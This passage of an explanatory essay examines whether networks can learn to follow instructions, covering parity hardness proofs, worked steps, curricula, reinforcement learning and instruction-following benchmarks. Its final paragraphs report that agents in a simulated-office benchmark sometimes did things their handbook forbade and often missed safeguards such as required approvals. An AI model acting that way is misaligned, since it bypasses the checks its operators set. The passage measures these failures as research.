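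So for networks of this kind, end-to-end training on random descriptions fails. An algebraic identity helps to explain why. Suppose that someone secretly reverses some of the switches, marked by a string $r$, and some of the description bits, marked by $t$. Then the network's target becomes

$$(s+t)\cdot(x+r) = s\cdot x + (r\cdot s + t\cdot x) + t\cdot r \pmod 2$$

where the dot means multiplying bit by bit and adding. The first term is the original $U$ and the last is a constant. The middle part is a parity of the 200 inputs over a hidden subset. A network with a symmetric start learns the altered target as readily as the original, so if it could learn $U$ it could also learn every parity of 200 bits. The description removes the hidden subset from the task that the trained agent faces, but the untrained network has to solve an equally hard problem to make any use of the description.

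This identity also extends the result to SGD, which can escape the SQ bounds. Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved that SGD on fully connected networks with a symmetric start can't learn the sum of its inputs modulo 8 from noisy labels in polynomial time, provided that learning parities with noise is hard, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. A similar reduction works for $U$. Suppose we have a noisy example of a hidden parity over 200 bits. We call half of the bits $s$ and the other half $x$, and multiply the label by $(-1)^{s \cdot x}$. Up to an overall sign, the result is a noisy example of a secretly reversed $U$, so a network that learned $U$ from noisy labels would contradict the assumption. The reduction proves nothing for exact labels, because Gaussian elimination can learn parities when there is no noise.

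A network's depth affects whether it can represent $U$, but not whether training can find it. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) analysed the same function, written as the product of $(x_i \text{ or } z_i)$ over all $i$, where $z$ marks the inputs to ignore. The paper obtained this function by turning the index of a hard class into an extra input, as the relocation argument does. No network of polynomial size with one hidden layer can approximate it even weakly, but a second hidden layer is enough to compute it exactly, as Malach and colleagues note. The single-rule network from the start, with its ten hidden units, was therefore shallower than any network of polynomial size that can take the rule as an instruction.

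### Shorter instructions

A uniformly random description of the panel names about 50 switches, whereas the instruction in the running example names ten. Restricting the training data to ten-switch descriptions doesn't make $U$ learnable. Leave the description bits where they are and rewire only the switches. For a given description, the original and rewired functions agree completely if the rewiring sends the ten named switches to one another's places, and are otherwise uncorrelated. The overall correlation is the fraction of ten-switch subsets that the rewiring keeps together in this way. Its average square, for $k$ switches out of $n$, is

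$$\frac{k+1}{\binom{n}{k}^2}$$

which is about $3.7 \times 10^{-26}$ for ten out of 100. The corresponding figure for a single unknown ten-switch rule was $6 \times 10^{-14}$. By this measure, an untrained network faces a worse task when the examples state the rule, because the rule changes from one example to the next and the network doesn't yet know how to read it.

With one named switch, though, the formula gives $2/100^2$, or 0.0002. This value shrinks only polynomially as the panel grows, so the argument no longer rules out learning to look up the switch, which is an ordinary task for a network.

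### A network that could learn it

$U$ is not inherently hard to learn. Suppose an algorithm is designed for labels that are sums of products of pairs of inputs, but isn't given the pairs. With 200 inputs, there are 19,900 possible pairs. The algorithm can treat whether each pair is in the sum as an unknown, then solve for all the unknowns by Gaussian elimination, using roughly 20,000 examples.

Abbe and Sandon proved that if some algorithm learns a family of functions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then a polynomial-size neural network with suitable starting weights reaches essentially the same accuracy when trained by SGD with one example per step. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which function in the family the network will have to learn. One starting network can even serve for every family learnable within a fixed polynomial limit on examples and on time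 per example, because it can emulate a general procedure that covers them all. The construction also tolerates a little noise in the weight updates.

So there is a network that learns $U$ by SGD, and it would still do so if its 200 inputs were shuffled. This refutes any claim that gradient training as such can't find an instruction interpreter. It doesn't contradict the failure of standard networks, because that failure depends on a symmetry that this network's carefully assigned weights lack. The obstacle is the combination of standard initialization and data that give training no initial signal to follow.

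### How far the result reaches

The proof doesn't cover transformers, so it doesn't cover language models. Attention lets a transformer compare one position in the input with another, which is most of what $U$ requires. But experience with parity suggests that transformers still have some of the same difficulty. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers could hand-construct transformers that compute parity, but found the function difficult for transformers to learn.

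A recent result in number theory has the same limits. Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, used the symmetry argument to prove that noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks can't learn the Möbius function. This function is 0 for a whole number divisible by a square above 1. For any other whole number, it is $+1$ if the number of prime factors is even and $-1$ if it is odd. The proof assumes that the network receives the number in one of two standard encodings, so, as Pozdnyakov points out, it doesn't cover a transformer with learned encodings, trained by SGD. He still expects the function to stay unlearnable in any meaningful sense. In experiments he cites, transformers could partly detect the numbers with square factors but struggled to beat guessing on the function itself.

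The theorem is also limited by its assumption of a symmetric start, which describes a network before any training. A model that has learned from a great deal of text no longer treats all its inputs alike, and it may already be able to match a number in an instruction about switches to an item in a list. The theorem applies to that model only at the beginning of pretraining, when the data are nothing like random bit strings.

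The hardness results depend a good deal on uniform randomness. Abbe and Boix-Adserà say that real data usually lack the exact symmetry their proof needs, and that extending it to approximate symmetry is an open problem. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) explains that gradient methods with limited precision cannot learn parity from uniformly random inputs, whereas a skewed distribution can reveal which bits are relevant and make the task easier. Human instructions are very far from uniform. Many are short, and people reuse the same words and constructions across thousands of tasks, so a learner can learn parts of the map separately.

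The last restriction is that the network is trained only on final answers. The label for a panel with ten named switches is one bit, which gives no information about any single product $s_ix_i$ until the network computes all the others correctly. Training data that also include the intermediate steps can remove this obstacle.

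## How worked steps and graded examples make the map learnable

Suppose that only four switches on the panel matter, numbers 12, 35, 58 and 90, and that each training example comes with a worked solution. The solution goes through the four switches in order and records whether the number that are on so far is odd (1) or even (0). If switches 12, 35 and 90 are on and switch 58 is off, it looks like this:

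| Switch | Position | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | on | 1 |
| 35 | on | 0 |
| 58 | off | 0 |
| 90 | on | 1 |

The last total is the answer: an odd number of the four are on, so the state is good.

Each total depends on only two bits, the previous total and the next switch, so a learner that doesn't know which switches matter can find them one at a time. The first total always equals switch 12, and it equals any other switch only half the time. After finding switch 12, the learner can combine the first total with each of the other 99 switches to see which combination always gives the second total. Finding four switches this way takes at most 394 comparisons of averages, and finding the panel's usual ten takes at most 955. Very rough averages are enough, because a right guess matches every time and a wrong one matches half the time. From the final labels alone, an SQ learner with a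 tolerance of 0.01 needs about 865 million queries for ten switches.

These steps give the rule away, since nobody could write them without knowing the ten switches. They supply the same 44 bits that a description would. The instruction interpreter $U$ is a different case, because the description is already part of its input and the steps only show how to use it. The worked solution now goes through all 100 switches, and the total changes only at a switch that is on and that the description names:

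$$t_i = t_{i-1} + s_ix_i \pmod 2$$

Each total depends on three bits: the previous total, switch $i$ and that switch's description bit. Written as $\pm1$, the change from one total to the next has a correlation of $\tfrac12$ with switch $i$ and with its description bit, and none with any other single input. The final answer has a correlation of only $\pm2^{-100}$ with any parity of the inputs. A learner that sees the steps can match description bits to switches one pair at a time.

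### Parity with and without the steps

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved two theorems about this difference in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. The task is to compute the parity of an unknown subset containing half of $d$ input bits. The worked solutions use a tree instead of a running total, giving first the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then those of fours, and so on up to the whole subset. The network learns to predict each result from the input and the earlier results. During training it receives the correct earlier results even where its own predictions were wrong, a method called teacher forcing.

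When training includes the worked steps, SGD reaches any chosen accuracy, and the network size, the number of examples and the number of updates all grow only polynomially with $d$. Gradient descent without the steps does no better than guessing unless the number of updates is exponential in $d$. After training, the network must use its own earlier results, so mistakes can carry over from one step to the next, but its error rate on the final answer is at most the sum of its error rates on the separate steps.

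The positive theorem is about a simple recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a summary forward. The network must be very wide, and training changes only the weights that update the summary. The negative theorem applies to full gradient descent, not SGD, and Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that it holds only for certain adversarial errors in the gradients.

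Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on 32-bit inputs. It learned the task easily with the worked steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

Wies and colleagues prove that their network can learn not just parity but any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, if the examples show all the steps. Any such function breaks down into a polynomial number of logic gates with a few inputs each, and the output of each gate can serve as a step. The panel's $U$ is one of these functions, because each of its totals depends on three bits. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn some of these functions from answers alone. Learning from steps takes a lot of supervision, though. For parity, the number of steps in each example grows in proportion to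 $d$, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number would be enough.

Kim and Suzuki proved a similar pair of results for a one-layer transformer that learns the parity of $k$ out of $d$ bits, where $k$ is a power of two. With tree-shaped steps and teacher forcing, a single gradient update is enough, given somewhat more than $d^2$ examples. The gradient for each step contains averages of products of three bits, which are the step's correct result and two candidates for its inputs. The product is 1 in every example if the candidates are the right ones, and otherwise averages to nearly zero. One large update therefore moves the network's attention to the right two inputs for every step at once.

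For training without steps, their lower bound gets stronger as the training set grows. In a small sample, different parities look slightly correlated by chance, which gives gradient descent a weak signal to learn from. In an exponentially large sample, these chance correlations disappear, and learning takes exponentially many updates.

Kim and Suzuki built much of the solution into the network. Its attention depends only on position, and a fixed function turns the average of two bits into their product, so training only has to find which two positions to combine at each step.

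Teacher forcing also helps a lot, because when the network has to build on its own results during training, early errors swamp the signal for later steps. Kim and Suzuki avoid this problem without teacher forcing by using a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones carry information. The network then learns one level of the tree per update, so $k = 32$ takes five updates. In their experiments with 32 relevant bits out of 64, networks stayed at chance when trained only on final answers, or on the steps with neither teacher forcing nor the filter. Training on the steps with either one was enough to solve the task.

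### The same function at every step

A language model applies the same weights to every token it writes. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the number of examples a learner needs. In their setting, an unknown function $f$ from some class reads the input and produces a token, then reads the input with that token appended and produces another, and so on for $T$ steps. The last token is the answer.

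The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension $D$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its members can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. If the steps are visible, $m$ examples show the value of $f$ on $mT$ known strings. The class can label these strings in at most about $(emT/D)^D$ ways. The logarithm of this count determines how many examples are enough, and it grows with $T$ only as $D \log T$. If the steps are hidden, the examples don't show which strings $f$ was applied to after the first. Each input has up to $2^T$ continuations, so $2^T$ replaces $T$ in the count and the logarithm grows as $DT$.

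Joshi and colleagues prove that some classes need a number of examples proportional to $T$ when the steps are hidden. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that essentially any rate of growth in $T$ between constant and linear occurs for some class. If the class is finite, its size alone gives a bound that doesn't involve $T$, whether or not the steps are shown.

Even then, hidden steps can make the computation infeasible. Joshi and colleagues consider an $f$ that takes a weighted vote of the last $d$ bits. When the steps are visible, a computer can find the weights quickly by linear programming. When they are hidden, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the answers, under an assumption about shallow circuits that follows from the security of RSA encryption.

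Later work removed the factor of $\log T$ for visible steps. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) established the best possible number of examples, but its learner must build an enormous graph for every new question. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) then reached the same number for binary tokens with a much simpler method, which trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and chooses each token by majority vote. A single predictor would have to be right at all $T$ steps, but with voting, most predictors have to be right at each step, and different ones can be wrong at different steps. The number of examples is then proportional to $D$ however long the chain is. For a chain of a million steps and a 1% chance of failure, 28 predictors are enough.

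Joshi and colleagues also describe a class that can express any computation. Each token records one step of a Turing machine: its new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. To produce the next token, $f$ computes from the earlier tokens which symbol is now under the head, then looks up that symbol and the current state in a table. Only the table is unknown. For a machine with $S$ states, it has $3S$ entries, one for each state combined with a 0, a 1 or a blank, and the learner fills it in by copying entries from the examples. The number of examples needed is proportional to $S \log S$ and doesn't depend on how long the machine runs.

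This bears on premise 3 of the relocation argument. A universal machine is one fixed table, so a learner that has filled in the whole table from worked runs can follow any program, including programs not in its training data. But this learner is built to reconstruct the tape from the record, and it fills in the table directly rather than by gradient descent. The transformer that Xu and colleagues trained on step-by-step runs of random programs is closer to practice because it learned by gradient descent.

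### Easy questions in place of worked steps

Easier versions of a question can also supply intermediate results. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied questions that combine facts in the prompt with facts the model must have already learned. One example prompt contains two facts, that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the question of what day John plays. To answer, the model has to supply the fact that quarterbacks play football. Following an instruction often requires the same mix of stated and unstated facts.

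Their $k$-fold composition task reduces this to permutations, or reorderings, of $N$ items. The input contains a starting item $x$ and $k$ permutations $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$. The network has to alternate them with $k$ hidden permutations $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, which are the same in every example and so have to end up in the weights:

$$f(\sigma, x) = \sigma_k(\pi_k(\cdots\sigma_1(\pi_1(x))\cdots))$$

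With five items and 16 links, each hidden permutation has 120 possibilities, so specifying all of them takes about 110 bits. Roughly $Nk$ examples contain enough information to identify the permutations. But Wang and colleagues prove that an SQ learner trained only on full-length questions needs either $N^{\Omega(k)}$ queries or answers precise to within $N^{-\Omega(k)}$. The $\Omega$ means that the exponent is at least some constant times $k$, so either the number of queries or the required precision grows exponentially with the number of links.

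The cause is much the same as with parity. Suppose that a guess and the truth agree on $F_i$ of the $N$ items at hidden permutation $i$. For random inputs, their final answers then agree more often than the chance rate of $1/N$ by

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{F_i - 1}{N-1}$$

Two random permutations agree on one item on average, so a learner that has 15 of the 16 links right and picks the last one at random has no expected advantage over chance. When all $k$ links are random and there are $N$ items, the average square of the product is $(N-1)^{-2k}$. For five items, this is about $5 \times 10^{-20}$ with 16 links, but $1/16$ with one link, which a learner can easily detect.

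Wang and colleagues therefore train a transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers on chains of one link, then two, then four, and so on up to $k$. The first layer learns the hidden permutations. Each later layer joins two chains of the length the previous layer can handle into one twice as long. About $k^4N^6$ examples per stage are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of links then multiplies the number of examples by 16, whereas it would square a requirement of $N^k$ examples.

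Wang and colleagues prove that training on all these lengths at once, without stages, also works. A layer gets almost no gradient until the layer below has learned its part, so the layers still learn in order.

Both proofs fix some of the network's weights in advance to suit the task, but a standard transformer behaved the same way in an experiment with chains of four links. It learned the task from 100,000 examples that mixed chains of one, two and four links, and failed when all the examples had four.

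For the panel, the obvious easy cases are descriptions that name one switch, then two, then three. The symmetry argument doesn't rule out learning to look up a single named switch, so a network could start there. Wang and colleagues' theorems suggest that it could then work up to descriptions that name ten switches, but they don't prove it, because they are about a different function.

### Rewarding only the final answer

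Reinforcement learning can replace worked steps only if the model sometimes reaches a correct answer on its own. The model writes its own steps, and training reinforces the attempts that end in a correct answer, so there is nothing to reinforce until an attempt succeeds.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* tests this on a task called chain-of-parities. The input is a string of $L$ bits. For each input bit $X_i$, the model writes a bit $Y_i$ of its choice, then a bit $Z_i$ that must equal the parity of $X_i$, $Y_i$ and the previous $Z$. The answer is correct only if every $Z$ is right. A model that guesses succeeds with probability $2^{-L}$, which is 1 in 65,536 for $L = 16$.

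The researchers first trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 1,024 complete solutions. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer with the right number of bits. The reward stayed at 0.1 because the model had learned only the format of the solutions, so worked steps had not been enough either. Each $Z$ is a parity of three bits that the model has to pick out from many, and 1,024 examples were too few for it to learn which three.

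If the model is shown all of a solution except the last $Y$ and $Z$, a guess is right half the time, so rewards are frequent. The model can also compare two correct endings to the same solution, in which both $Y$ and $Z$ are flipped, which makes it easier to learn how one depends on the other. Once it can do the last step, training also hides the step before, so the model has only one new step to learn at a time. The researchers' method adjusts how much of each example it reveals based on recent rewards. With this method, the model learned the task in under 700 iterations. An earlier method, which cuts solutions at every possible point and trains on all the pieces together, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

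The gains on mathematics problems were smaller. The researchers rewrote a set of grade-school problems in base 7 to make the numbers unfamiliar. After training on worked solutions, the same 1B model reached 14.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 24.5% with partly revealed solutions. The method didn't help on problems that a model could already solve almost every time. It also needs a full solution, so it makes better use of worked steps but can't replace them.

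Including easy questions in training can sometimes make the map learnable. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the input lists the links of two chains of $n$ points, in any order, and a starting point. The model has to name the end of the chain containing that point. It may write down other points along the way, but only the final answer is rewarded. If a fixed share of the training questions start within a few links of the end, a one-layer transformer learns in polynomial time to follow the chain link by link. If every question starts far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time exponential in $n$.

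The proof assumes that the model already has a slight preference for moving forwards along a chain, which it would have to get from pretraining. Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, on systems of equations. The model scored 52.9% on the hardest questions when trained only on those, without worked steps, and 96.2% when trained on an even mixture of easy and hard questions.

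Worked solutions can be useful even when they are rare. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained models on parities of all $d$ bits. A share $p$ of the training sequences included the running totals, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to imitate both kinds of sequence. With probability $p$ they wrote out the totals and got the answer right, and otherwise they guessed.

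This mixture is a problem if the model always picks the most probable next token. Sequences with running totals begin with the first bit of the input, and sequences that give only the answer also begin with that bit half the time. After writing it, the model continues only if $p$ is greater than $(1-p)/2$, that is, if $p$ is above one third. Below that, the model always stops after one bit and is right half the time. With 50 bits and $p$ equal to one quarter, even training on about ten million sequences did not change this.

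Reinforcement learning then raises the share of answers that include running totals. These answers are always right and guesses are right half the time, so each round of keeping only the correct answers doubles the odds that the model writes out the totals. Starting from 1%, the share passes one third after six rounds, and the model then gets every case right. Tsilivis and colleagues prove for a simplified model that this works in polynomial time if worked examples aren't exponentially rare. But the model must learn the worked method during pretraining. In their hardest test, multiplying seven-digit numbers with steps in 10% of the examples, it never did, and reinforcement learning couldn't help.

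### Steps in human text and code

Tsilivis and colleagues assume that the internet contains correct worked solutions even for very hard tasks, though perhaps not many. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes web text as a compressed record of the thinking behind it, with the steps usually missing. Each description seems right for a different kind of text, since an arithmetic textbook prints the steps of a long division and an invoice prints only the total.

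Code is a useful source of worked steps. The text of a program rarely includes the values its operations produce, but anyone can run the program and print them. Developers can therefore generate exact worked steps in any quantity for a goal that somebody can write a program to check. They can't do this for a goal that people can recognise but can't write a program to check.

Human steps also vary between writers. One person might count the switches from left to right and another from right to left, which gives different running totals for the same rule. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) examines hidden parities with noisy labels and steps from several generators. On the panel, this variety would weaken the signal without destroying it. If every writer took the ten relevant switches in a random order, the first running total would match each relevant switch 55% of the time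 and each irrelevant switch 50% of the time. A few thousand examples would be enough to detect the difference.

Models can write some of the missing steps themselves. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), researchers split documents at several points and had a model write reasoning at each split that led from the earlier text to the later text. Training on the expanded documents improved prediction of new text more than training on rephrased copies did. The researchers warn that a stronger model may pass on its own knowledge in this reasoning, so the improvement may not come from the steps alone. They also note that the earlier work on latent thoughts found no such improvement on mathematical web pages.

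The model that writes these passages can see where the reasoning has to end up. This helps a lot if the later text is a detailed conclusion, but it hardly helps with a hidden parity, because the answer is a single bit and half of all the wrong subsets would give the same bit.

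## How far training on some instructions carries over to others

The panel has about 17 trillion possible ten-switch instructions, and a training set can include only a tiny share of them. Premise 3 of the relocation argument therefore requires a map that also works for descriptions the network wasn't trained on. Worked steps help with this too, because they break a task into parts that other tasks share.

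### Learning the parts of a task

*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how many tasks a model has to practise before it can do every task in a family. Each task has $T$ steps, and each step applies one of $D$ possible operations to the input and the results so far, so the family has $D^T$ tasks. On the panel, a worked solution for ten switches has ten steps, and each step adds one of 100 switches to the running total, so $D = 100$ and $T = 10$.

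During training, the learner gets worked examples of $n$ tasks chosen at random. It then gets a few worked demonstrations of a new task and has to identify all $T$ of its operations. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that some learner can do this with a probability of at least 98% if

$$n \ge D \ln(100DT)$$

For the panel, this comes to 1,152 training tasks, plus 112 demonstrations of the new one.

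The bound follows from counting the combinations of a step and an operation, of which there are $DT$. To recognise an operation at a given step, the learner must have seen it at that step at least once, but it doesn't need to have seen any two particular operations together. A random task omits a given operation at a given step with probability $1 - 1/D$, so $n$ tasks all omit it with probability at most $e^{-n/D}$, which is $1/(100DT)$ when $n$ is at the bound. The chance that training missed any of the $DT$ combinations is therefore at most 1%. (The other 1% allows for demonstrations that happen to be misleading.)

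This result depends on the steps. Without them, each ten-switch rule is one indivisible operation out of 17 trillion, and by the same formula, training would need about 600 trillion random tasks, enough to include practically every rule.

The theorem makes generous assumptions. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes the training tasks are independent draws from one distribution and the learner has infinitely many worked examples of each. The learner in the proof also uses a statistical test, not gradient descent, to choose from a finite list of candidate operations.

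Abedsoltan and colleagues therefore trained a transformer on parities of $k$ out of $d$ bits. Each prompt contained a series of inputs with their running totals, followed by a new input. The model had to work out the rule from the prompt, with no change to its weights (in-context learning). With $d = 15$ and $k = 7$, there are 6,435 parities. After training on about 122 of them, the model was more than 95% accurate on unseen ones, while models trained without the running totals stayed near chance. About the same number of training tasks was enough for every $k$ from 3 to 7, although the possible parities increased from 455 to 6,435.

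The model also seems to have learned the parts that the theorem describes. For $k = 3$, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state correctly predicted which bit the model would add next between 91% and 100% of the time.

The pattern was similar for other kinds of task. In one test, the model applied a sequence of additions and multiplications, and training on a few hundred sequences was enough for it to handle a family of more than 33 million. In another, it translated a word through a chain of languages, such as English to French to German and back to French. Training on a few hundred chains was enough for it to handle about a million, but the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, not its logarithm. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate along the chain, which their theorem doesn't take into account.

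### A missing part and a missing combination

Random training tasks are likely to cover all the common parts. Abedsoltan and colleagues used parities of three bits out of ten as tasks and deliberately left some out to see what happens when parts are missing.

In the first test, a model trained without any task that had bit 5 in second place, such as (1, 5, 7), scored 45.6% on those tasks, no better than guessing. In the second, a model trained without any task that contained both bit 4 and bit 6, such as (2, 4, 6), scored 96.2% on those tasks.

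The first failure occurred even though the model had plenty of training tasks. If every task lists its bits in ascending order, as all the paper's examples do, 20 of the 120 possible tasks have bit 5 in second place. The model trained on the other 100, including 16 with bit 5 in first or third place. A person who had learned to add bit 5 in one place would expect to do the same in another, but the model had apparently learned this separately for each place. In the second test, the model had trained on bits 4 and 6 in all the relevant places, but never together, and it combined them without difficulty.

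Such a gap can be hard to notice. Under ascending order, bit 9 comes first in only one of the 6,435 seven-bit parities, so a random sample of 122 tasks is unlikely to include it. On average, fewer than 4% of the unseen tasks would put a bit in a position that no training task had covered, so the model could fail on all of them and still be more than 95% accurate overall.

### From demonstrations to instructions

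All of these models had to infer the rule from worked demonstrations, without a description in words. A set of operations carried over to new tasks, as did the ability to recognise them in a new arrangement. The experiment didn't test whether a network can connect the words "switch 37" to the right switch.

With a written list of switches, the agent would no longer have to infer the rule, but coverage could still matter in the same way. A network never trained on lists with "37" as the second number might fail on such lists, unless it had also learned that the order makes no difference. Zhu and colleagues' model translated using new phrasebooks in its prompt, which is evidence that this kind of learning can work with explicit descriptions, although the phrasebooks always had the same form.

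Robots provide a more direct test, because their instructions state the goal. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained simulated robots to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible instructions. Robots trained on few instructions did poorly on new ones, even when the training set included every object, container and button at least once. With 16 instructions, chosen so that every pairing of object and container, object and button, and container and button occurred exactly once, the robot succeeded on 78.2% of the instructions it hadn't practised. Training on all 64 gave an overall success rate of 78.6%.

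Missing pairs mattered here but not in the parity experiment, probably because that experiment left out only one. If a robot trains on only four instructions that cover all the values, each object always goes into the same container. The robot can then ignore the part of the instruction that names the container and still perform perfectly in training. The parity model had seen nearly every other pair of bits, so its training data contained plenty of evidence that the parts could vary independently.

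The robots that failed had often learned the necessary movements. In one case, further training with a single demonstration per task raised success on new combinations from 0.4% to 54.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the robot already had the skills but could not choose the right ones when given an unfamiliar instruction. They also found that when one part of a task depends on another, such as when two objects must go into different containers, training has to cover the relation between the parts as well as each part separately.

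More data of the same kind may not help. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image models' accuracy dropped by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations of familiar features. More images of the same combinations did not close the gap, but a greater variety of concepts improved generalisation.

### Unfamiliar instructions in ordinary language

English instructions have no fixed number of steps and no complete list of operations, so nobody can check a training set for gaps the way Abedsoltan and colleagues could. Researchers instead test language models on kinds of instruction the models are unlikely to have been trained on.

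Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench to test whether training on some instructions carries over to others. An older test, IFEval, has 25 types of condition that software can check, such as a minimum number of words. By 2025 even some models with two billion weights scored above 80% on it. IFBench attaches conditions of 58 new types to ordinary requests, such as a ratio of two statements to every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to the older conditions.

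They also varied the training of an eight-billion-weight model and found effects much like those in the parity experiment. Many conditions in the instructions contain a number, such as the maximum number of sentences. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. Removing all conditions about length or keywords from training also hurt performance, but removing those about upper and lower case or formatting made little difference. So training on one kind of instruction carries over to only some other kinds, and it isn't obvious in advance which.

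Models have improved a lot since. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent set of test results, ranks Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. Part of the improvement may come from training on more types of instruction rather than from a more general skill, because the benchmark's 58 types have been public since 2025 and developers can train on similar ones.

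Rewording can also cause failures. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dong and colleagues that presented each task in several close variants and counted it as solved only if the model got all of them right. Scores fell by 18.3% of their original value for GPT-5, the most robust model, and by 61.8% for the least robust. Some of this drop occurs because passing several tests is harder than passing one, but a model that reliably understands an instruction should usually pass all the variants or none.

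### Many conditions at once

Models can follow each instruction in a list and still fail to follow the whole list. In a test called IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. According to Kutomanov, the best of 20 models included 68% of the words when the list had 500, and most of the errors were omissions. The strongest models included nearly all the words until the list reached a certain length and then declined more sharply, which *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) calls "threshold decay". In a test by Eliav that Kutomanov also reviews, five models each gave almost no flawless answers once there were 80 rules, however the rules were laid out.

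Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, examined smaller numbers. She gave 15 models between 1 and 12 conditions for a piece of text and checked the results with software. A typical prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar" and "wind". Averaged over models, the chance of meeting any one of $k$ conditions was about

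$$72\% \times 0.922^{k-1}$$

With eight conditions, this is about 41%, but the models met all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, meeting every condition in at least half of its answers with up to six conditions, but not with seven. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate fell below half at three conditions or fewer.

Vasileva found that failing one condition made a model only slightly more likely to fail another, so the chances of meeting each condition roughly multiply. Eight independent conditions, each met 41% of the time, would all be met less than 0.1% of the time. The figure of 5.7% is higher because some models do much better than average and some conditions are met much more often. Asking models to plan first did not help. Letting them check and revise their answer, or taking the best of five attempts, added at most one or two conditions to the number they could meet.

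Models follow conditions much better when each applies to one part of the text than when each applies to the whole text. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on writing documents from an outline with up to 80 conditions, each attached to one section, such as writing that section in German. GPT-5.5 scored an average of 0.96 out of 1. When the conditions applied to the whole text, no model scored above 0.85 on any set of tasks, although there were about a tenth as many conditions. GPT-5.5's score fell to 0.71, and Claude Fable 5's fell from 0.88 to 0.65. The scores are approximate because a language model judged whether some of the conditions were met, and it agreed only moderately with human judges.

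These scores count the share of conditions met, so they are not directly comparable with Vasileva's all-or-nothing rates. But in both these results and the experiments on worked steps, a model can follow a long description more reliably if it can deal with one small part at a time. The panel's instruction is easy in this sense, because the agent can look up each of the ten switches without considering the others.

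### Understanding an instruction and keeping to it

A model may misunderstand an instruction, or understand it and still not follow it. Training on more kinds of instruction may fix misunderstandings, but it won't necessarily stop a model from losing track of a rule it already understands.

Vasileva tried to separate failures to understand an instruction from failures to carry it out by comparing partial and full success. A model that writes 48 words when asked for 50 fails the condition but gets a partial score of about 0.96, because it evidently understood what it had to do. The difference between the partial score and the strict pass rate was about 50 percentage points for avoiding repeated words, which requires attention throughout a text, and about 2 points for including a given word. Performance also tended to fall fastest on conditions with a large difference as other conditions were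 added. Partial success is imperfect evidence of understanding, though, because a model that ignored a ban on repeated words would still use many words only once.

Kutomanov tested rules that are almost impossible to misunderstand. Each one replaces one word with another wherever it occurs in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, could follow about 37 of these rules at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly. He also describes an earlier experiment in which the rules were scattered through a long conversation. Repeating them all at the end raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average, so some of the failures came from losing track of the rules rather than misreading them.

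Agents that work under a long set of standing rules fail in a similar way. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated companies with files, email and chat, and told them to do office work according to a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Each of the 65 tasks had its own version of the rules, so an agent could not rely on what it remembered from similar handbooks. Software checked an average of 12.7 criteria per task, including whether the agent had done anything the handbook forbade. In July 2026, the best agent, Claude Fable 5, met all the criteria in 36.2% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol came next with 23.5%.

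Agents can do most of the work well and still have these low rates. Allowing one failed criterion raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 21.9% to about 46%. If the criteria were independent, an agent that met each one 92% of the time would meet all of them in about 36% of attempts. But the missed criterion was often an important safeguard, such as an approval.

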